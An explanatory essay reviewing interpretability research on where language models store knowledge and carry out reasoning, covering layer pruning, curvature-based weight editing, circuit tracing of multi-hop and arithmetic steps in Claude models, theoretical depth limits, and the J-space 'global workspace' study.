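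In a separate comparison, a Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write an answer.

The vulnerable and redundant layers differ between models, so results from one model are a poor guide to another. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted layers, arithmetic failed most after the loss of deeper layers in Qwen but middle layers in Llama. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that redundant layers are concentrated in particular regions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo but spread throughout the Qwen models.

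Accuracy can also fall while the reasoning remains intact. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes reasoning models that, after pruning of individual weights rather than layers, reach the correct answer but then repeat themselves and never commit to it. Any test that requires a final answer would count such a response as a failure.

### Is knowledge lower down than reasoning?

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, place knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with two prompts. Under the "fast" prompt, models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. Under the "slow" prompt, they were asked to think at length first. The researchers measured knowledge by accuracy on fast answers and attributed any gain from slow answers to reasoning. Qwen 7B scored 67.8 per cent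 on MMLU with fast answers and 71.8 per cent with slow ones, so they attributed four points to reasoning.

To locate recall and reasoning in the network, Yang and colleagues compared each layer's activations under the fast and slow prompts, using a standard measure of similarity between sets of activations. In both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the activations remained similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. They inferred that the models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers under both prompts, and that slow thinking adds reasoning in the higher layers.

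But the upper layers prepare the next token, and one prompt called for a letter while the other called for the start of a long discussion. These layers would probably have diverged even if neither answer had involved reasoning.

A fast answer isn't necessarily recall, either. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model was asked how many ways a department can assign 20 courses to 10 professors, with two courses each. It immediately chose the correct option, 20!/2¹⁰. The model may have guessed or done some reasoning in the forward pass, but they would count the answer as knowledge either way.

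In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesized division between lower and higher layers. They sorted 24 benchmarks by whether the questions mostly require recall or reasoning, and ran the questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without letting it answer. At the last token of each question, they measured what share of the activations was close to zero. In the lowest four layers, this share did not differ significantly between the recall and reasoning benchmarks (p = 0.19). Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt changed the order of the benchmarks considerably, but the difference between the two groups was still not significant (p = 0.21).

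This shows that an apparent difference between benchmarks can come from something as trivial as the last word of the prompt. The lower layers could still hold knowledge, since a layer could retrieve a fact without changing how many of its activations are near zero.

In their other, more informative test, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the correct option from the model's activations just before it answered. On two sets of factual questions, the classifier improved through the middle and late layers of all three models tested. For Qwen on the science questions of SciQ, its best accuracy was 69 points higher than always choosing the most common answer letter would give. On logic and mathematics questions, the classifier barely beat that baseline in Llama and OLMo. It did better in Qwen from about layer 20, beating the baseline by up to 18 points on logic and 11 on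 mathematics.

The answer to a factual question often becomes readable fairly high in the model, which fits poorly with a strict division between knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the upper ones. The model could still retrieve the fact in a lower layer and match it to an answer letter in a higher one. For the reasoning questions, the answer may not exist before the model starts writing, or the model may not know it. Wang and colleagues didn't remove any layers, so they couldn't test which ones either kind of question needs.

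### Sorting weights by how widely the model uses them

A layer is a crude unit for separating abilities because it contains many different weights. A single MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 59 million. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate abilities within the matrices.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. Nudging the trained weights in some direction may raise the loss steeply or hardly at all, and curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards. A direction used for memorising one passage can be very steep for that passage but almost flat on average. Suppose a nudge in a direction that helps the model with grammar raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 texts, so the average rise is 0.1. A nudge of the same size in a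 direction that helps it recite a single passage raises the loss on that passage by 10 but has no effect on the other 999 texts, so the average rise is only 0.01.

Merullo and colleagues estimated this average curvature from each matrix's input activations and the gradients at its output, which measure how changes in that output would affect the loss. They used these statistics to split each matrix into components and rank them by curvature. In layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in each layer, keeping the highest-ranked components until these accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and removing the rest.

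| Task | Share of original accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Both kinds of factual question require the model to understand the question and produce an answer, but when the question comes with a source text, the model doesn't need to have stored the fact. The edited model did much better with the text, which suggests the edit damaged stored facts more than the ability to use them. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 per cent for companies' chief executives but changed little for countries' largest cities. Some facts evidently depend on directions that the model also uses for many other things, so even recall doesn't have a single place in the weights.

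The logic result needs more caution. To illustrate improved reasoning, Merullo and colleagues show the edited model correctly answering "False" to the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the original model got wrong. But the edited model grouped the terms incorrectly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and these mistakes happened to produce the right answer. When a question has only two possible answers, a model can get it right without reasoning well, so accuracy alone can't show that its reasoning was sound.

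### Arithmetic on the side of memory

The edit damaged mathematics more than factual recall, even though arithmetic might seem to belong with logic because long multiplication takes many steps. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

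One possible reason is that the model had memorised many small sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a model with seven billion parameters to store all their totals. Merullo and colleagues also consider that exact calculation may depend on narrow mechanisms the model uses for little else. A mechanism for carrying digits would be a general procedure within arithmetic but rarely useful in ordinary text, so it would have low average curvature even if the model had never memorised the sum it was given.

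Curvature thus separates widely used directions from rarely used ones, which only partly matches the distinction between reasoning and memory. Curvature also depends on the texts used to measure it, so the directions needed for arithmetic would probably show high curvature in a collection made up mostly of sums. The separation is closer to Shea's distinction between general procedures and responses to particular contents, though a rarely used general procedure could still be classed as memory.

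This matters for the pruning studies because many of them use GSM8K to measure reasoning. A model that can no longer add will fail GSM8K even if it can still work out which numbers to add. To find out whether the reasoning had failed, one could let the pruned model use a calculator, or score its choice of operations separately from its results.

### Vulnerability and cost

None of these maps measures how much computation an ability takes. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B accounts for about 3 per cent of the computation in its 32 layers, and deleting the wrong one can ruin its arithmetic. Arithmetic may take more or less than 3 per cent, because other layers may contribute to it and the deleted layer also did other work. Llama-2-70B could lose nearly half its layers with little effect on MMLU. The full model still runs those layers for every token, so nearly half of its layer computation is barely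 needed for that test.

Redundancy can even reverse the order. Suppose a model computes a conclusion separately in three places but retrieves a fact in only one. Deleting any one of the three may leave the conclusion intact, while deleting the single place where the fact is retrieved destroys the fact. The conclusion would then look less dependent on the network's computation than the fact, even though the model used three times as many operations on the conclusion, assuming each place did equal work. The edit of OLMo-2 doesn't change the number of operations, because the edited matrices are the same size as before, but the edited model gets more arithmetic problems wrong.

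## How many inference steps can a model take without writing them down?

Deleting a layer can show that a model needs it for arithmetic, but not how the model gets from 36 + 59 to 95. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to trace the intermediate steps within a forward pass. It produces diagrams that researchers can use to study, one prompt at a time, how much of the computation goes into recognising the input and how much into drawing conclusions from it.

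### How circuit tracing works

Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs that consists of features. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer, and its activation is

a = JumpReLU(w · x)

Here w is the direction that activates the feature, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. An active feature can add to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. The substitute is trained to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs with as few active features as possible. After training, roughly a hundred features are active at each token.

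On an 18-layer test model, the largest substitute led to the same next token as the original MLPs for only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute's output is off and keep the original model's attention patterns. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, though it may get there by a different mechanism.

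Because the attention patterns no longer change, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activation of feature s and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, while a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.2. They contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to "Texas". If the threshold is 1, "Dallas" on its own could activate "Texas", but "state" couldn't.

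An attribution graph shows all these effects as arrows between features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group by hand those that seem to do the same thing. To test the graph, they suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

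### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer depends on an intermediate result, called the bridge, that the question doesn't mention. Here the bridge is Texas.

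The simplified graph has six groups of features. Three respond to the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate features for Texas. The "capital" features activate features that favour the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas features and the capital-name features make "Austin" likely, partly through a sixth group that favours "Austin" specifically. The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised association contributes to the answer alongside the two-step route.

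The interventions show that the two-step route matters. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, Haiku no longer identified the state but still named state capitals, mostly Albany or Sacramento. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku gave Sacramento a probability of 97 per cent. Features for the Byzantine Empire led to Constantinople with 93 per cent, but the researchers had to strengthen them eightfold, compared with twofold for California. The second step therefore works for many different intermediate places, but less readily for one that isn't an American state.

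Each hop on its own is recall, since Haiku learned in training that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model infers by using the result of the first retrieval to make the second.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along several paths at once. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates "the sum is near 92". Another path finds the last digit. A feature for "ends in 9" leads to "add a number ending in 9", then to a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, and then to "the sum ends in 5". A number near 92 that ends in 5 is most likely 95.

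The combination features amount to a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs them because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a single feature directly detected that two digits add up to 5, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input across those two cases would equal its total input across 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both correct cases exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong cases must exceed it too. The network therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs before it can form the general category "adds up to 5", so in this case forming a concept at run time takes an extra step.

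Interventions mostly confirm that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as though it had added 9 to 9, but hardly changed its estimate of the sum's size. Suppressing the features for a final 9 made it answer 91, though adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

The diagram labels in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* allow a rough count of what the groups do in the two examples.

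| | Groups that register the input | Groups that could count as either | Groups that pass on a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 3: "capital", "state", "Dallas" | 1: a capital is needed | 2: Texas, Austin |
| 36 + 59 | 6: rough size, exact value and last digit of each number | 2: "add about 57", "add a number ending in 9" | 6: three combinations, three properties of the sum |

The two sides come out about even, but the count depends on debatable choices. Texas is inferred from Dallas, but it is also a category, because its features respond to many different Texan contexts. The addition table could count as recall. Few of the groups have to be computed one after another. The addition graph has about fourteen groups, but its last-digit path is only four or five steps long.

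The table also leaves out the step of recognising that a problem calls for addition. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for combining a 6 and a 9 active in a list of academic references, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for combining 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The addition itself worked as it did for 36 + 59, but the model first had to recognise that it should add the volume number to that year. Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining how it did so to future work.

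### Holding on to a silent result

A model can also use an intermediate result in later forward passes without writing it down. When Haiku had to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced words in the middle of the line as well as the last one. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the new line ended in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

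A model can therefore carry out a chain of unwritten steps over several forward passes. But the layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues suggest that later tokens can make much use of each result only if it appears in the lower half of the model.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Two such examples can show that Haiku sometimes reasons in steps, but not how often.

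The method also probably undercounts both sides. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku names the opposite of "small", for example, the features for "antonym" seem to work partly by changing where attention goes, which the graph can't show. If choosing which information to combine is part of an inference, the graph omits part of the inference.

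Many active features recognize something obvious, such as that a prompt contains numbers, and researchers mostly leave these out when they simplify the graphs. A group's share of the features can also differ greatly from its share of the influence on the answer. In three simple factual prompts, including "The capital of Peru is", a core of features shared across languages made up 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the features in the graph, but between 10 and 58 per cent of the paths to the answer ran through it.

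### What multi-hop accuracy can show

A more direct approach is to ask multi-hop questions, forbid any written working, and see how accuracy changes with the number of hops. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of recalling each fact, independently of the others, it will recall all the facts needed for 81 per cent of two-hop questions and 73 per cent of three-hop questions, so its accuracy would fall even if it combined facts perfectly. Experimenters therefore have to test each fact separately first. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model took every step, because it may have used a shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin.

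In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues looked inside models for signs of each hop. They found substantial evidence that the models identified the intermediate answer, but weaker evidence that they then used it. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites this paper among several from 2024 that located likely intermediate answers in the middle layers.

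*Hopping Too Late*, also from 2024, suggests that the second hop is weak because a model may identify the bridge only after the layers that could have retrieved the next fact have run. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it again. The model could then answer some questions it had got wrong. They counted a question as solved if any choice of layers worked, which makes success easier, but the copying would seldom have helped a model that lacked the facts.

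The swaps in Haiku later tested the same idea in more detail and in a stronger model. They show that Haiku computes the bridge early enough for the second hop, which then uses it. Haiku can do something similar with arithmetic. When it calculates (4 + 5) × 3 = 27, the features for 4 + 5 provide the intermediate result, 9. By default these features also make the model more likely to answer "9", so other features have to signal that the calculation isn't finished.

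### The limit in theory

Tian and colleagues show that a model can take many more inference steps than it has layers. The layers run one after another, but many tokens can combine information at the same time.

In one task, the prompt lists pairs such as 1→2 and 2→3 and ends with a starting number. The model has to say which number comes a given number of steps later. In an idealised transformer for this task, the first layer joins the two members of each pair. In every later layer, a token takes in everything held by any earlier token that shares a number with it.

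For example, a four-layer model might be given the pairs 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and so on, in order, with 1 as the starting number. In the second layer, the final token finds the pair 1→2 and reaches 2. Meanwhile, the token for 3→4 takes in the pair before it, so it now holds 2, 3 and 4. In the third layer, the final token matches that token on the number 2 and reaches 4. By then, another token holds every number from 4 to 8. The final token matches that one in the fourth layer and reaches 8, seven steps along the chain from 1.

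A favourable order allows more. If 3→4 comes after both 2→3 and 4→5 in the list, its token can take in both neighbours at once, so the stretches triple in length with each layer instead of doubling. For L layers, Tian and colleagues put the greatest number of steps between these bounds:

2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ steps ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

| Layers | Steps possible in any order | Steps possible in the best order |
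|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |

The lower figure fits an earlier analysis by Sanford and colleagues (2024) of a similar task. They constructed a transformer that follows k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is also four layers for seven hops.

Tian and colleagues then trained three-layer transformers and tested them on pairs that didn't occur in training. Accuracy was perfect for three steps, 46.1 per cent for four and 25.1 per cent for five. For four steps, the model got about 90 per cent right when the order was favourable and about 20 per cent otherwise. A third of random orders are favourable, which would give about 43 per cent overall, close to the measured 46.1. The model's errors therefore depended largely on whether the information could reach the final token in time.

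For a model with 32 layers, the lower bound would be more than two billion steps. But the theory allows a token to hold as many separate items as it needs, while a token in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 numbers to hold them in. The doubling also requires every link to be in the prompt, so that distant parts of the chain can join up before anything connects them to the starting point. When the facts are stored in the weights instead, nothing in particular prompts a model to retrieve the capital of Texas until something has activated Texas. Hops between remembered facts therefore probably have to happen largely one after another, which uses up layers much faster.

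### Proofs without written steps

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tested a harder kind of inference. Their problems list some facts and some rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and ask whether a given statement follows. The depth of a problem is the number of rounds needed to reach the statement, applying every usable rule in each round. If the statement doesn't follow, the depth is the number of rounds until the rules produce no new facts.

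They trained small transformers from scratch on problems up to depth 6 and took several precautions against shortcuts. For example, a problem with more rules is more likely to have a provable answer, so they added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. They also let the model see the whole problem in both directions and trained it to write out proofs as well as answer directly. Training on written proofs raised the accuracy of eight-layer models' direct answers by an average of 19 percentage points on types of problems not seen in training.

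The table gives the accuracy of direct answers for models with a width of 256. The first figure in each cell is for depth 5 and the second for depth 6. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Layers | Random problems, one condition per rule | Random problems, three conditions per rule | Hierarchical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% / 85% | 60% / 59% | 54% / 53% |
| 4 | 92% / 92% | 65% / 60% | 58% / 57% |
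| 8 | 98% / 95% | 90% / 81% | 69% / 62% |

The models had trained on random problems, so the hierarchical ones test whether the ability carries over to a different structure. The two-layer model did surprisingly well on rules with one condition. It may have used remaining shortcuts, but such rules also allow the doubling that Tian and colleagues describe. A model given A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E can derive A→C and C→E in one round and A→E in the next. If rules have several conditions, the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially, so proving one statement after another becomes more practical.

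Readouts from the eight-layer model fit this explanation. For rules with one condition, most answers settled after roughly the logarithm of the depth in layers, or about three layers for depth 6. For rules with three conditions, most answers settled only after about as many layers as the problem had rounds.

Vompa and Tammet also trained deeper models, with up to 128 layers. On hierarchical problems up to depth 6, the deeper models' direct answers became about as good as answers with written proofs. Beyond depth 6, which the training problems didn't cover, written proofs remained better. In theory, the number of layers should only need to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so six rounds should take far fewer than 128 layers. Vompa and Tammet note that their models needed many more layers than the theory predicts, and they can't fully explain why.

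### Missing steps or a missing bridge?

In these proofs, models are limited mostly by how many inference steps they can take. Vompa and Tammet labeled each input token with its role, such as fact, condition or conclusion, so the models didn't have to work out these categories themselves. Accuracy still depended strongly on the number of layers. In deeper models, a simple readout was also more reliable at identifying which intermediate statements were provable. Each of those statements is used to derive the next, so a model that runs out of layers will also lack the intermediate statements it needs for later steps.

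For questions about the world, a bridge can be missing because the model doesn't know a fact, such as which state Dallas is in, and extra layers wouldn't help. It can also arrive when too few layers remain to use it, even if the model has plenty in total. The swaps in Haiku suggest that the next hop usually succeeds once the model has a strong enough bridge, and swapping intermediate concepts in the J-space also changes a model's conclusions. But the depth score of Csordás and colleagues didn't rise with the number of hops, so ordinary language models don't seem to use more of their layers when a question has more steps.

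The evidence supports two dependent retrievals from memory in a single pass of Haiku, and three to six steps in small models trained only on multi-step tasks. Larger models probably have enough layers for longer chains than they normally carry out, but ordinary training doesn't reliably place each result where the next step can use it. If a model finds "Texas" in too late a layer to look up the capital, writing "Texas" solves the problem, because the model can then use all its layers for that lookup. Writing the step down doesn't correct a wrong retrieval, so a model that places Dallas in Oklahoma will write "Oklahoma" and give the wrong capital.

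## How much of a model's internal activity takes part in deliberate reasoning?

While a model infers the bridge in a multi-hop question, such as Texas from Dallas, its activations also represent the language of the text, the part of speech of the current word and sometimes the length of the line. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, tries to separate the representations a model reasons with from the rest. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

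The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run side by side without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared store that all these processes can read. Someone working out why an engine won't start can say what they are considering, but not how they recognise the word "engine". The researchers therefore looked for representations that a language model is ready to put into words, then tested whether it also reasons with them. They take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

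### The Jacobian lens

Suppose someone nudges the residual stream slightly at one layer and one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that token and, through attention, at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all such effects, with an entry for every pair of a nudged number and a number that changes as a result. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

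J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. The average runs over all passages, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix instead of running the remaining layers, and then apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U × norm( J_ℓ × h_ℓ ) )

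The function norm rescales the vector, W_U is the output matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

Averaging over texts shrinks effects that occur only in particular texts. Suppose a nudge of 0.01 in a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.02 in every passage, but raises the score of "eight" by 0.02 only in the one passage in a hundred that is about counting legs. The average effects per unit of nudge are 2 for "spider" and 0.02 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

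Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U × J_ℓ. These vectors far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would have 128,000 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation, so the definition of the J-space limits how many can be combined. The J-space consists of all sums of k J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25. Any activation can then be split into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

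### Twenty-five words, fewer ideas

To measure how much the J-space contains at a given moment, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. This took a median of about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained.

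These figures apply to layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up the model. The lens mostly gives noise below this range and just shows the next token above it.

Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which of them appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared in at least one layer of the band, and one or two appeared at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to represent the category "animals" through the words for its members. When the list switched to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

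The model has more trouble holding an idea while calculating than while holding a second idea. It was told to concentrate on two things at once while copying out a sentence. Citrus fruits and farm animals often appeared at the same token, but a citrus fruit and the answer to 3² − 2 almost never did. The answer reached the lens's top five in 72 per cent of trials when the model also had to think about citrus fruits, compared with 95 per cent when the sum was its only extra task.

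### Swapping the bridge

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6.

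They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge with a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the new bridge in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the bridge took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that later layers used the bridge to find the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps changed the answer directly, as could happen if the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer 8.

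These swaps show that the J-lens vectors matter, but other representations of the bridge might matter just as much. To find out, the researchers located each bridge without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same bridge through different clues, and subtracted the average for all bridges. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of the resulting vector lay in the J-space. They then swapped its two parts separately on 90 questions:

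| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match the new bridge |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the bridge's representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the bridge's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

Some of the J-space's advantage is built into the method, because the lens selects directions that strongly affect what the model writes. But selecting a direction because it leads the model to write "spider" doesn't guarantee that it will also lead the model to the right number of legs.

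The drop from 28 to 6 per cent suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new bridge into the J-space. But holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original bridge there, so the drop could instead come from later layers receiving two conflicting bridges. The test shows that the bridge in the J-space usually overrides the other, but not that the remainder would have no effect without the conflict.

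### What fails without the J-space

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over narrower or wider bands of layers. They left in place the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the answer itself. They tested the altered Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Result | Tasks |
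|---|---|
| At or near the intact model's score, even with the widest band | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Multi-hop questions, decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, translating, writing sonnets |
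| Held up much better with written working than without | School maths word problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Multi-hop accuracy fell almost to zero, which fits the idea that the J-space supports reasoning. The trivia result fits less well. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things a model does without its J-space. Yet the model did badly on trivia, where it had to produce the answer, and well on multiple-choice exam questions. As in the layer-pruning studies, the form of the answer affected the result, so the ablation doesn't neatly separate reasoning from recall.

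The researchers explain the maths result by saying that a model no longer has to hold an intermediate result in the J-space once it has written it down. That is plausible, but the design of the test probably contributed to the result too. When the model is about to write "21", that number is one of the most likely next tokens, so the ablation does not remove it. A model that has to answer immediately may need 21 only as an intermediate result that it never writes down, and then the ablation can remove it.

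On ordinary text, the ablation changed most next-token predictions much less than it changed answers to multi-hop questions. The exceptions often depended on a description of the context that the model had formed but not written out, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. Without that description, the model still wrote fluently, but generically.

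### Automatic and flexible use of the same information

The ablation compares tasks that differ in many ways. A more careful experiment used the same information throughout and changed only what the model had to do with it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, for example, without naming the language, and set it one of four tasks:

- continue the passage
- say whether the passage switches to another language partway through
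- name the language
- answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it

After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage's language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. Results were similar for eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, so a concept can be present in the J-space without the model using it for the task.

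The researchers call the first two uses automatic and the last two flexible. However, they made the swap only at the tokens of the question and left the passage unchanged, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued the text.

A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every token. The model read text with lines of equal length, which it can continue correctly only if it tracks how many characters fit on a line. When it continued the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. The swap did change its answers to questions, from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the line length and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. Numbers appeared in the lens at the most tokens when it was asked for the first letter, even though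 it never wrote a number in that case.

The model therefore had the line length available in every case, but moved it into the J-space only when it had to report the length or use it in an unusual way. The distinction is harder to apply to new tasks. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition.

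### 21, then 42, then 49

When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written working, the intermediate results appear in order. At the final token, 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 at about 79 per cent, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers confirmed the order by changing the activations directly. Changing the 21 altered the answer only at around 71 per cent of the depth, and changing the 42 only at around 79 per cent.

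The results appeared in the same order in Sonnet 4.5, and swapping them showed how the model used each one. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The model also seemed to combine "times" and "2" into one concept, "doubled". Replacing that concept with "tripled" made the model answer 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

In this calculation, steps that depend on earlier ones clearly happen in successive layers. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models didn't use more depth for problems with more steps. One reason both findings can hold is that their depth score measured how much each layer affects later tokens. Opus computes 21 and 42 at the final token, just before it answers, so these steps could leave the score unchanged.

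More steps also needn't require more depth. If the answer to a simple sum, like the answer to a longer calculation, becomes available only near the top layers, the longer calculation could use layers that the simple sum leaves mostly idle. An average over layers would then hardly change, even though the model had done more inference.

The models probably differ as well. Llama 3.1 8B no longer needed any of the numbers in a sum beyond about the middle of the network, but in Sonnet 4.5 the 49 still depended strongly on the token "7" in the late layers. Sonnet is newer and far more capable, and may have learned to spread a calculation over its layers. But this comes from a close study of one kind of calculation, so it gives little evidence of how often Claude models work this way.

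### From variance to computation

Even if the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activation variance, it may account for a larger share of the computation. Variance depends on squared length, so a J-space component with 30 per cent of an activation's length, at right angles to the rest, accounts for only 9 per cent of the squared length. The number of operations doesn't depend on length.

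A small component can also have a large effect on the next layer. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the MLPs and found that, within the band, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions. If an MLP amplified the 30 per cent component tenfold and the rest not at all, their outputs would have lengths of 3 and 0.95. If those outputs were also at right angles, the small component would supply about nine tenths of the squared length of the combined output. This is only an illustration, since real MLPs are nonlinear and may amplify other directions too, but it shows that a small share of the variance could have most of the influence.

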